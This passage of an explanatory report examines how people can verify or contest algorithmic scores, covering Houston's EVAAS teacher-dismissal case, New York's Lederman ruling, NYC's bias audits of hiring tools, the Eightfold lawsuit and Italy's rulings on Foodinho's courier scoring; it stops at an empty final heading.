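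The Houston Independent School District maintained, including publicly in its *EVAAS Value-Added System* (2014), that it never dismissed anyone for the score alone. The court found that the record indicated otherwise. Four teachers had learned by letter that the board had accepted a recommendation to terminate them because of their pupils' poor progress, as reflected in value-added scores. The district had also approved severance packages for dozens of others it had proposed to remove for performance and lack of pupil progress.

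### What SAS kept secret

SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not disclose them to the teachers or the district. Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of teaching credited to them. At most, they could look up results for pupils still at their own school. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and had not hired anyone else to do so.

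Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, had much more access to the scoring model than a teacher could get. The National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*, written by the teachers' other expert, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, reports that after months of negotiation, SAS let Rothstein view its program code on a laptop in its lawyer's San Francisco office. He still couldn't reproduce the scores, and said the district's information about the model was "far from sufficient".

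Rothstein built a different value-added model and ran it on Houston's data, and its rankings of teachers were quite different from SAS's. This is evidence that a teacher's rating depended on the choice of model, but it doesn't show that SAS made a mistake in its calculations.

The court called a score accurate if SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data. It treated whether the method measured good teaching as a separate question. Every score in Houston might have been accurate by that definition, but nobody outside SAS could tell.

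### The district's internal challenges

A teacher facing dismissal had a right to a hearing before an examiner and could bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence. But the hearing did not give the teacher the data or code needed to find an error in the score.

Houston also let staff challenge their performance bonuses, which depended partly on EVAAS. Grier (2012) reported one year's results to the school board in the *2010-2011 ASPIRE Award Inquiry Report*. Of 21,528 employees considered for a bonus, 856 submitted inquiries, and 38% of these led to a change. But two-thirds of the inquiries concerned personnel matters such as attendance. Only 34 were about value-added scores, and seven of those led to changes.

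Six of the seven inquiries resulted from a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test is too easy to show how much the strongest pupils have learned. The problem had lowered the scores of about 30 teachers across the district, but only about one in five of them submitted an inquiry. The small number of inquiries about value-added scores was therefore poor evidence that the scores were right.

### The due process ruling and the settlement

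The US Constitution bars public bodies from depriving people of property without due process. Most of the union's members had contracts that gave them a property right in their jobs, at least until the current term ended. They were therefore entitled to know the reason for a dismissal in enough detail that they could show any error in it.

The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples had since been destroyed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested again. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director. The Houston court held that teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores for themselves.

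The district replied that the Constitution doesn't require that teachers be able to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point". But Houston calculated the index to two decimal places, and teachers at −1.99 and −2.01 received different ratings. The district also argued that due process didn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The court agreed, but concluded that the district then had to stop basing such decisions on secret algorithms.

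The court refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, but it rejected the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection with effective teaching. Federal law requires very little of a policy to show such a connection, and Rothstein had agreed in testimony that there was "pretty good evidence" linking EVAAS scores to teachers' effects on test results. The court did not decide whether the scores were accurate, and neither did the Texas appeals court that dismissed the school districts' case in 2025.

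The Houston case was settled without a trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that in October 2017 the district agreed to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the restriction applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. On that account, Houston could use value-added scores in dismissals again if it found a way for teachers to check them.

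### Why one correction can change other scores

Houston told teachers that it couldn't recalculate an individual score once it had posted the reports. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, and that could change every other teacher's report. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that a teacher can't verify one score without the data behind all of them.

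An invented district with four teachers shows how this happens. Their classes had identical earlier results, so the prediction for each class is the average of the four. The district then corrects a data-entry mistake in teacher D's results, which lowers D's class average from 74 to 70. The standard error is 1.9 throughout.

| Teacher | Class average | Index before | Index after | Change in rating |
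|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | −2.1 | −1.6 | "well below" to "below" |
| B | 69 | −0.5 | 0.0 | none |
| C | 71 | 0.5 | 1.1 | "no detectable difference" to "above" |
| D | 74, corrected to 70 | 2.1 | 0.5 | "well above" to "no detectable difference" |

The correction lowers the overall average from 70 to 69. Teacher A's rating therefore improves, although nothing about A's class has changed. If A had been dismissed for an index below −2, the cause would have been a mistake in a colleague's records that A could not have seen.

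In a district with 1,000 teachers, the same four-point error would move the average by only 0.004 points and everyone else's index by about 0.002, which would matter only to a teacher almost exactly at a cutoff. So the link between teachers' scores was a weak reason for refusing to correct a single one. SAS could have kept the district's average fixed and recomputed the challenger's score from corrected data, with very little unfairness to anyone else.

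Mistakes that affect many classes at once are more serious. If a fault in converting the results of Spanish-language tests took four points off a tenth of the classes, the average would fall by 0.4 points, enough to change the ratings of teachers who had none of those pupils. As in Massachusetts, the district would have to rerun the whole analysis rather than correct only the reported scores, and decide what to do about teachers whose ratings fell as a result.

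A fixed standard would weaken the link, because corrections to current data would not change the standard. Until 2012 Houston used one, comparing growth with the state's 2006 results. It then switched to comparisons within the current year.

### A score of 1 out of 20 in New York

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, on Long Island. New York State gave her a growth score of 14 out of 20 for 2012–13 and 1 out of 20 for 2013–14, which moved her from "effective" to "ineffective". The state offered no way to appeal, so she went to court. In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), Justice Roger McDonough set aside her 2013–14 score.

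Her pupils did well in both years. In the first, 68.75% met the state standard in each subject. In the second, 61% did so in English and 72% in maths, against a state average of 31%. The state answered that she was confusing achievement with growth. It had compared her pupils with others who had similar earlier results, and 26 of 32 had done worse. The distinction is fair, because a class can be far above average and still learn less than expected in a year.

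But the test may have had little room to show growth by the highest-scoring pupils. One of Lederman's pupils scored 394 in third-grade maths, in the 100th percentile. The model predicted 399 for the next year, but the pupil scored 377, with 64 questions right and two wrong. This counted as growth of only 27 out of 100.

McDonough was most troubled by the fixed shares of teachers in each category. Regardless of pupils' results across the state, 7% of teachers would be rated "ineffective" and another 9% "developing". This is a good objection to the word "ineffective", since some teachers would get that label even if everyone taught well, but it is a weaker objection to the ranking itself.

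McDonough also found convincing evidence of bias against teachers with very high- or low-scoring pupils. The state's economist had offered some evidence against this. Among the 100 teachers whose pupils had the most similar earlier results, 15 were in the bottom two categories, about the same as the 16% statewide. McDonough thought the comparison lacked detail, and it did not explain why Lederman's score had dropped by 13 points and then largely recovered the following year. Her class was small, and two of her experts knew of no published research claiming that scores based on a single year are reliable.

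#### A different legal ground

Lederman used a New York procedure for challenging state agencies' decisions. She had to show that her score was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning it had no sound basis in reason or the facts. The Houston teachers won on the narrower point that they couldn't check their scores, but lost when they argued that the scores were irrational. The legal tests partly explain the difference. The federal court considered whether the policy could plausibly serve its purpose, while McDonough considered whether the state could justify one teacher's result.

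Lederman could therefore rely on an implausible result that the state couldn't explain, without needing the program code or a re-computed score. This approach is probably more practical for someone with an extreme score, but it would do little for a teacher whose index was wrongly calculated as −2.01 instead of −1.99.

The remedy was also narrower. McDonough cancelled only Lederman's score. He did not rule on growth scores in general, as Woodruff (2016) noted in *Court rules in favor of teacher who challenged APPR score*. He considered the wider challenge moot because the state had by then introduced an appeal procedure and suspended the use of these scores in employment decisions until after the 2018–19 school year.

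### The case for value-added scores

SAS rejects the charge that EVAAS is a black box. SAS's *Topics in Value-Added Modeling* (2023), prepared for Michigan, accepts that the program code is proprietary but points out that the methods have been in the open literature for more than 20 years. Outside researchers have replicated the models for their own studies. This reasonably answers the complaint that nobody can evaluate the method, but it doesn't help a teacher who suspects that SAS used the wrong class list.

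The company also presents evidence that the scores are fair. Its *Topics in PVAAS Reporting for Pennsylvania* (2023) reports that teachers' results in seventh-grade maths had almost no correlation with the share of poorer pupils in their classes (−0.001) or with pupils' earlier achievement (0.07). But *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)* (2020), a study of more than 1,700 teachers in the Houston district, found EVAAS about as valid and reliable as other value-added models but possibly more biased, because scores differed with the make-up of the school.

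SAS reports that about half the teachers with low three-year scores still had low scores three years later. The company presents this as a sign that teachers can improve. It also means that a district that dismissed every low-scoring teacher would lose many who would later have scored better.

The strongest evidence that the scores measure something important comes from pupils' later lives. The economist John Friedman was one of Houston's expert witnesses, according to *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017). Friedman, Raj Chetty and Jonah Rockoff found that pupils whose teachers had high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. The district also cited research by William Sanders, the developer of EVAAS, that a teacher's effect on learning lasts up to four years.

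Such findings are a good reason for a school system to care about value-added scores. But they describe averages over many teachers, and a measure that predicts pupils' earnings on average can still be badly wrong about an individual teacher. Friedman and his colleagues also used a different model from Houston's.

Supporters also argue that the alternatives are worse. SAS quotes a large study funded by the Gates Foundation and led by Tom Kane, who also testified for Houston. The study concluded that value-added scores combined with other measures, such as classroom observations, were better in almost every way than the evaluations schools were then using. That may well be true, but a district that combines several measures can still let teachers check each one.

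### What a challenger needs to re-compute a score

To repeat the whole calculation, a challenger would need:

- the list of pupils linked to the teacher, with the share of teaching credited for each;
- those pupils' current and earlier test results;
- the same records, with names removed, for every other teacher and pupil in the comparison;
- the equations, and the rules for excluding results, handling missing ones and converting between tests;
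- the program code, or a working copy of the version that produced the score;
- intermediate results, such as each pupil's predicted score, to trace any mismatch to a particular step.

Texas now publishes part of this for a newer EVAAS model, which the state uses to check the data behind districts' teacher bonus schemes. SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024) gives the equations and most of the data rules. The final step calculates the teacher's result as the percentage of pupils' scores that reach or exceed their predictions. If 48 of 60 do, the result is 80%. A teacher who received the 60 predictions could check that figure by hand.

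Checking the predictions is harder because they depend on statewide averages and relationships between tests, so someone would need everyone's records to confirm them. The published rules are also incomplete. SAS excludes a result that is wildly out of line with a pupil's others, but one condition for excluding an unusually high result is that the comparison score be below "a certain value", which the rules don't specify.

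Teachers can check their own class lists, and Pennsylvania has a process for this. An independent expert could check the rest by running the full calculation under a confidentiality agreement, if SAS supplied a working copy of the software and let the expert see the code. The expert could also run the software on records for invented pupils whose teachers' effects were known in advance. This would test the software without revealing real pupils' results or publishing SAS's code, but it wouldn't catch wrong class lists or other mistakes in the real data.

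## New York City: yearly bias audits of hiring tools

New York City has required yearly outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under *Local Law 144 of 2021* and rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted in 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has compared its results for applicants of different sexes and races.

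The audit is scheduled, and it is external in that the auditor can't work for the employer or the company that makes the tool. But the auditor doesn't re-score anyone's application, and the law gives applicants no way to challenge a score.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that gives people a score, classification or recommendation and helps an employer screen them for a job or promotion in the city. Examples include tools that rank cover letters, rate technical skills or predict "culture fit". A computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights, so a keyword filter that a recruiter designed entirely by hand would probably fall outside the law.

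For the law to apply, the employer must also rely on the score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

An employer needs an audit if it ranks applicants by a formula in which the software's score counts for 40%, and a skills test and a recruiter's rating count for 30% each. If it changes the weights to 35% for the score, 35% for the recruiter's rating and 30% for the test, it no longer needs one, although the software is the same and its score matters almost as much.

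An employer that uses a covered tool must get a new audit every year. It must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, including the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it began using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It can do both in a statement on the jobs page.

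The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day.

The auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. But employers hire the auditors, who depend on them for repeat work.

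### Calculating the impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides the number selected from each group by the number who applied. This is the group's selection rate. The impact ratio is then

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. A hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

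| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 |

US enforcement agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8. If the tool had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78.

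The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb rather than the legal test for discrimination, and it does not account for chance. With 100 applicants of each sex, a tool that favoured neither would still produce a gap of ten or more about one time in six. The city's rules do not require auditors to report a margin of error.

Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other passing mark. In the city's own example of an audit, 25% of Asian women and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median for "culture fit", a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that ratio can keep using its tool, provided it publishes the figure. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so two more above the median would have raised their ratio to 0.56.

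A low ratio might still help someone bring a case under other laws that prohibit discrimination. But federal action on such evidence has become less certain. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June argued that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

### Errors that don't change the ratio

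The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool's scores are any good. A tool that scored applicants at random would do very well in this audit, because it would select about the same share of every group.

A low ratio doesn't prove that the scores are wrong either, since one group of applicants may have more relevant experience. Unlike the study of science tests by Guo and colleagues, a bias audit has no human scores to settle the question.

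For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median for all applicants, then compares those shares. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers don't generally use the median as their cutoff.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 140 are men and 60 are women. The impact ratio at that cutoff is 6% ÷ 14%, or 0.43. This can happen if the men's scores are more spread out, with more men at both the top and the bottom.

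Yearly audits can also miss drift if they use old data. One of the city's examples allows an employer to submit three years of records. Suppose a tool selected 50% of men and 50% of women for 33 months, then an update cut the women's rate to 30% for the last three. If the number of applicants stayed steady, the women's rate over the whole period would be

(33 × 50% + 3 × 30%) ÷ 36 = 48.3%

The published ratio would be 0.97, even though the ratio since the update was 0.60. An auditor could find the change by reporting each quarter separately, but the rules do not require this.

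### Why so few employers post audits

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The students found no audit for 95% of the employers, but not all of these employers necessarily broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may not have given the scores enough weight for the law to apply. Others may have sent notices by email or posted an audit where the students didn't find it. Still others may have broken the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is right.

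Two employers can use the same software on similar applicants, yet only one may need an audit, depending on how each combines the score with other evidence. Outsiders usually can't see how an employer combines them, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool isn't covered.

An employer also has a reason to keep a bad result private, because publishing a low impact ratio could attract a discrimination lawsuit that would cost much more than the city's fines. The reports that outsiders can find are therefore probably more flattering than a random sample would be. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the earlier study had 386 impact ratios from 13 distinct reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers could choose not to publish results that looked bad. The Texas districts, by contrast,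 chose scores that they thought were wrong.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. There was no central list, so the work took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. An industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, but such software doesn't always include automated scoring, though it often does, and the city's law wouldn't cover every company that uses it.

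Just over half the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit calculates many ratios, comparing people by sex, by race and by both together. The city's example of a selection tool has 23 ratios. If each had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, and the results were independent, about 60% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios are therefore likely to be chance results for small groups. None of the low ratios in the study came from comparing men with women overall.

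#### Missing data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and several audits had far more people without it than with it.

The researchers calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.

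When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, the lowest possible ratio was below 0.8 in 70% of cases. They acknowledge that the method makes an extreme assumption about the missing applicants. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. A sensible auditor would report such ranges alongside the ratios, particularly for small groups, where a few missing people can greatly change the result.

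#### Test data and borrowed data

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. The city allows test data if there are too few real records for a statistically meaningful audit, but the employer must explain how the auditor obtained or generated the data.

Some of these tests were nearly worthless. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number function instead of the tool, so they couldn't show how the tool treats people. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

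Audits based on real records can also mislead, because the rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely entirely on other employers' records. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed likely to share some results. A pooled audit can help judge a tool in general, but it may not reflect the results at an employer that uses a much higher cutoff than the others or attracts very different applicants.

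#### Old audits that disappeared

Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier results. The researchers had to exclude one report from their study because it disappeared before they saved a proper copy.

Researchers could find a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 are not necessarily missed audits, because some employers may have stopped using the tool. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's, so a new audit can contain hardly any new evidence about an employer's tool.

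Comparisons were difficult even with both reports. Without a version number, a reader couldn't tell whether a changed ratio came from new software or different applicants. The law also requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but this date was missing for 86% of the audits.

#### Ten recommendations

The researchers propose ten changes for future laws of this kind:

1. Employers should send audits to the enforcing agency, which should publish them all in one place. Employers should also post them at a standard web address.
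2. Old audits should stay online when new ones appear.
3. Audits should follow a standard format that software can read, and include the tool's version number and the dates of the data.
4. Audits should cover more kinds of discrimination, such as by age, disability and pregnancy.
5. Auditors should have more access to the system itself.
6. Auditors should analyse the results of applicants whose race or sex is unknown and report the resulting uncertainty.
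7. Auditors should explain how they combined data and use measures that reflect employers' real cutoffs.
8. Clear guidelines should govern any overall verdict, such as "passed".
9. Reports should name the people responsible for the tool and explain how the employer acts on the results.
10. Employers should register an audit before using a tool, and the agency should enforce the law with clear penalties.

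The first two changes would cost little and make the others easier to check. Registration would also reduce the uncertainty about missing audits, but only if the law stopped employers from deciding for themselves whether their tools are exempt. The researchers leave auditor licensing for later work. None of the ten changes would require a person to re-score applications, so even a much better audit could miss a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

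### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective".

DCWP mainly waited for complaints. The city received very few and had not tried to find out why. To see what happened to complaints, the state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and found that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

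A small number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers obey the law. Applicants may not know that software scored their applications, let alone that the software's audit used random numbers. If most calls go to the wrong office, the count also misses complaints from people who do notice a problem.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors then examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how the companies published the results. They also found that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

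The 17 violations were only potential, because no tribunal had ruled on them. But even if half turned out to be lawful, DCWP would have missed most of the actual violations. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and every company on those lists had published an audit. The comparison therefore doesn't cover employers that should have published one and didn't.

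Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, including all those that seemed to share results. DCI would benefit from stricter enforcement, as would a law firm that advises employers, but their accounts agree on the main figures.

#### The city's reply

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their audits and, where appropriate, use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

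The agency declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. This weakens the first part of its reply, since an agency that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them.

In January 2026, DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for more investigations and higher penalties. The promised changes should help DCWP handle complaints and spot faults in published audits. Monitoring renewals could also help it catch an employer that posts one audit and then stops. But an employer that has never published anything would still be hard to find unless someone complained.

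### What a rejected applicant can do

Suppose a hiring tool misreads the dates on a woman's CV and records ten years of experience as one. Her score falls from 4 out of 5 to 2, and nobody invites her to an interview. In the audit, she is one of the 60 women the tool did not select. Correcting the error would raise the women's impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.82, but the published summary would not change if the audit were already finished.

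Local Law 144 doesn't entitle an applicant to see her score, correct dates that the tool misread on her CV, or have a person reconsider her application. She can ask what type of data the tool collects, where it comes from and how long the employer keeps it, if the employer hasn't already published this. The employer then has 30 days to reply. She might learn from the reply that the tool uses CVs, but she wouldn't learn that it had misread hers.

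The notice to applicants must explain how to request another selection process or a disability accommodation, if one is available under other laws. But the City of New York's rules specify that they do not require an employer to provide an alternative process, so an applicant who dislikes the tool may have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper therefore overstates what applicants get when it describes the notice as informing them of a right to "opt out".

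The law does not affect any right to sue under other legislation. Someone who suspects racial discrimination can still bring a case, but the woman whose CV was misread may have no discrimination to prove.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

In January 2026, two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software helps employers choose applicants. They argue that a 1970 federal law already gives people the right to see and dispute hiring scores, and they want to represent everyone in the same position. Fortune (2026) names Microsoft and PayPal among the employers that use the software.

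In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They say the company combines applications with information from sources such as career sites and its own database, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before a person reads their applications. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

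#### Is a hiring score a consumer report?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is best known for letting people check their credit reports, but it also covers reports used for hiring. The applicants' argument has three steps:

1. A "consumer report" includes information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that an employer is expected to use in deciding whether to hire them. A score for likely success at work fits this description.
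2. A company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for a fee, in order to supply reports to others, is a "consumer reporting agency". Eightfold does this for employers.
3. Such an agency must make certain disclosures and give people a way to review and correct their reports. Eightfold doesn't, so it is breaking the law.

The applicants make similar claims under a 1975 California law. Lee and Loring (2026) point out in *AI Hiring Under Fire* that the lawsuit doesn't claim the algorithm is biased. To win, the applicants would only need to prove that the law applied and that Eightfold did not follow it. They would not need impact ratios or access to the code.

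The possible penalties are much larger than New York City's. Mondaq's copy of the article gives damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. For a class of one million people with one violation each, damages would total $100 million to $1 billion.

#### Eightfold's answer

Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that, in its request to dismiss the case, the company argued that producing software that employers build into their own systems for internal use does not make it a consumer reporting agency.

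This is a serious objection to the second step. If an employer sorts its applicants' CVs in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet's maker has not supplied a report on anyone. Eightfold's position is stronger the more its product resembles that spreadsheet, and weaker if the company adds information that neither the applicant nor that employer supplied, or uses other customers' data to produce the score.

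Federal guidance from 2024 set a similar standard. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the act, wrote that a company could be covered if it generated scores using data from sources other than the employer receiving them, or if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm. The complaint relies on this guidance, which the bureau withdrew in May 2025 along with many other guidance documents. The applicants can still use its reasoning, but they can no longer cite it as the agency's current view.

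#### The state of the case

Eightfold moved the lawsuit from California state court to federal court on 2 March 2026, according to AI CERTs, and in April asked the judge to dismiss it. On 1 October, Mills still described the case as a test of whether scoring tools fall under the credit reporting law.

A win for the applicants would help the woman with the misread CV if the law covered the company that scored her. She could point out that she had ten years of experience, much as people dispute mistakes in their credit reports. A win would probably do less for someone whose facts were correct but whose score was too low because the model weighted those facts wrongly, since correcting a record doesn't get a second person to judge the application.

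*The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), a TechTarget opinion article, argues that legislators should settle the matter instead of courts stretching an old law to cover new software. Legislation would take longer, and applicants would have no such right in the meantime. But legislators could create a right that fits automated scores better, by letting applicants see the score, correct the facts behind it and ask a person to reconsider the result.

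## European couriers and drivers: regular evaluations and human review

Under New York City's law, a rejected applicant can't make an employer explain or reconsider an automated score. People in the European Union have had a limited right of this kind since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Article 22 covers decisions that software makes on its own and that significantly affect someone. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, but it must let the person give their point of view, contest the result and ask a human to step in.

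Couriers and drivers have tested this right against the companies whose apps score them. A 2024 EU directive on platform work adds a scheduled check to these individual challenges by requiring an evaluation at least every two years. The platform conducts the evaluations and reviews the challenges itself. Data protection authorities and courts provide outside checks, but not on a fixed schedule.

### How Foodinho scored its couriers

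Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. For years it gave each courier an "excellence score" from 0 to 5. Couriers booked their work in slots, usually of one hour, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms*. The company released new slots on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and couriers with higher scores could choose first.

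The Italian data protection authority explained the calculation in its second decision on the company, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). The software used a courier's last 28 days on the app, gave recent work more weight, and combined four measures, whose weights differed by city. The weights below are for Florence, and the marks are for an invented courier.

| Measure | Weight | Mark (0–5) | Points |
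|---|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% | 3 | 1.35 |
| Customer feedback | 33% | 4 | 1.32 |
| Work in high-demand hours, mostly weekend dinners | 17% | 2 | 0.34 |
| Turning up for booked slots | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.26 |

Each mark also depended on the other couriers in the city, because the software stretched the results so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 5. Suppose customer ratings in a city run from 4.0 to 5.0, and our courier has 4.8. The mark for feedback is

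(4.8 − 4.0) ÷ (5.0 − 4.0) × 5 = 4.

If everyone rated below 4.6 then leaves, the same 4.8 earns

(4.8 − 4.6) ÷ (5.0 − 4.6) × 5 = 2.5.

In Florence that would lower the courier's total by half a point, even though customers think no less of the courier. (This example ignores the next step, in which the software stretched the totals in the same way.) As with Houston's value-added scores, nobody could fully check one person's score without data on everyone else.

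Foodinho's own records showed that many slots filled up completely, and that this happened every day in Rome and Milan. A courier with a low score could therefore lose work, although the company maintained that couriers were free to book any slot on offer.

### The 2021 and 2024 decisions

The authority first fined Foodinho in June 2021, for €2.6 million. The company managed 19,000 couriers at the time, according to Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021). Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* says the company had to give couriers a way to contest automated decisions and regularly check that its algorithms' results were fair and accurate. GRC World Forums quotes the authority as saying the checks were needed because errors and biases might reduce a courier's deliveries or exclude a courier from the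 platform. JD Supra describes a similar order that year against Deliveroo's Italian business, with a fine of €2.5 million.

In October 2022 a Foodinho courier died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence, and the company's system sent his account a deactivation message. Press reports of the message led the authority to inspect the company again. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million, partly because the company had not significantly changed how it handled couriers' data since the first decision.

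#### The evidence of human involvement

Foodinho argued that its scoring wasn't fully automated, and submitted an expert report that found 198 manual changes by staff across Italy in seven days. The authority answered that staff had changed existing scores or the number of places in a slot, but had not assigned the original scores. The number of changes was also small for a company with thousands of couriers. If 10,000 of them worked that week, staff could have changed the scores of at most 2%.

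The report's evidence on closed accounts had a more basic flaw. The search covered only closures that the records linked to a staff member's email address, so it couldn't have found an account that the software had closed by itself. The report also argued that the workload was light enough for people to handle, but it counted 3,768 closures in almost ten months, while the inspectors found 6,369 in all of 2022, or nearly 40% more per day. The company's system also automatically blocked 53,861 accounts that year.

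Couriers could complain about their customer feedback, but they couldn't see which customer or order it came from, so a courier would have struggled to show, for example, that a bad rating was the restaurant's fault. These complaints covered only one of the score's four measures. Foodinho gave the authority no information on how it handled them or how they ended.

The inspectors also found that the system gave every courier in Italy a rating of 4.5. It was left over from an older version of the app, and the company's staff did not know what it meant. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reports that outside researchers found a "hidden rating" in the app, separate from the excellence score. A rating that is the same for everyone probably does little harm, but a company can't verify its scores if it doesn't know which ones it keeps. Foodinho removed the 4.5 in January 2024.

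#### What the order left open

The 2024 decision again ordered periodic checks of whether the algorithms' results were correct and accurate. Foodinho had 60 days to start and another 90 to finish the first round. The order did not set an interval for these checks, require a re-score of any sample or name an outside checker. It did require Foodinho to review at least every six months which staff in other countries could see Italian couriers' data.

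In November 2023 a court in Palermo ruled that three of the four measures were discriminatory: orders delivered, high-demand hours and missed slots. Together they made up 67% of the score in Florence. Checking accuracy alone would also have missed this problem, because Foodinho could have calculated all three correctly and still broken the law. The authority thought that customer feedback, the fourth measure, could also be discriminatory, because it depends on how customers perceive the courier. It ordered safeguards against this and a new check whenever Foodinho changed how feedback affected the score.

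### What Foodinho did in response

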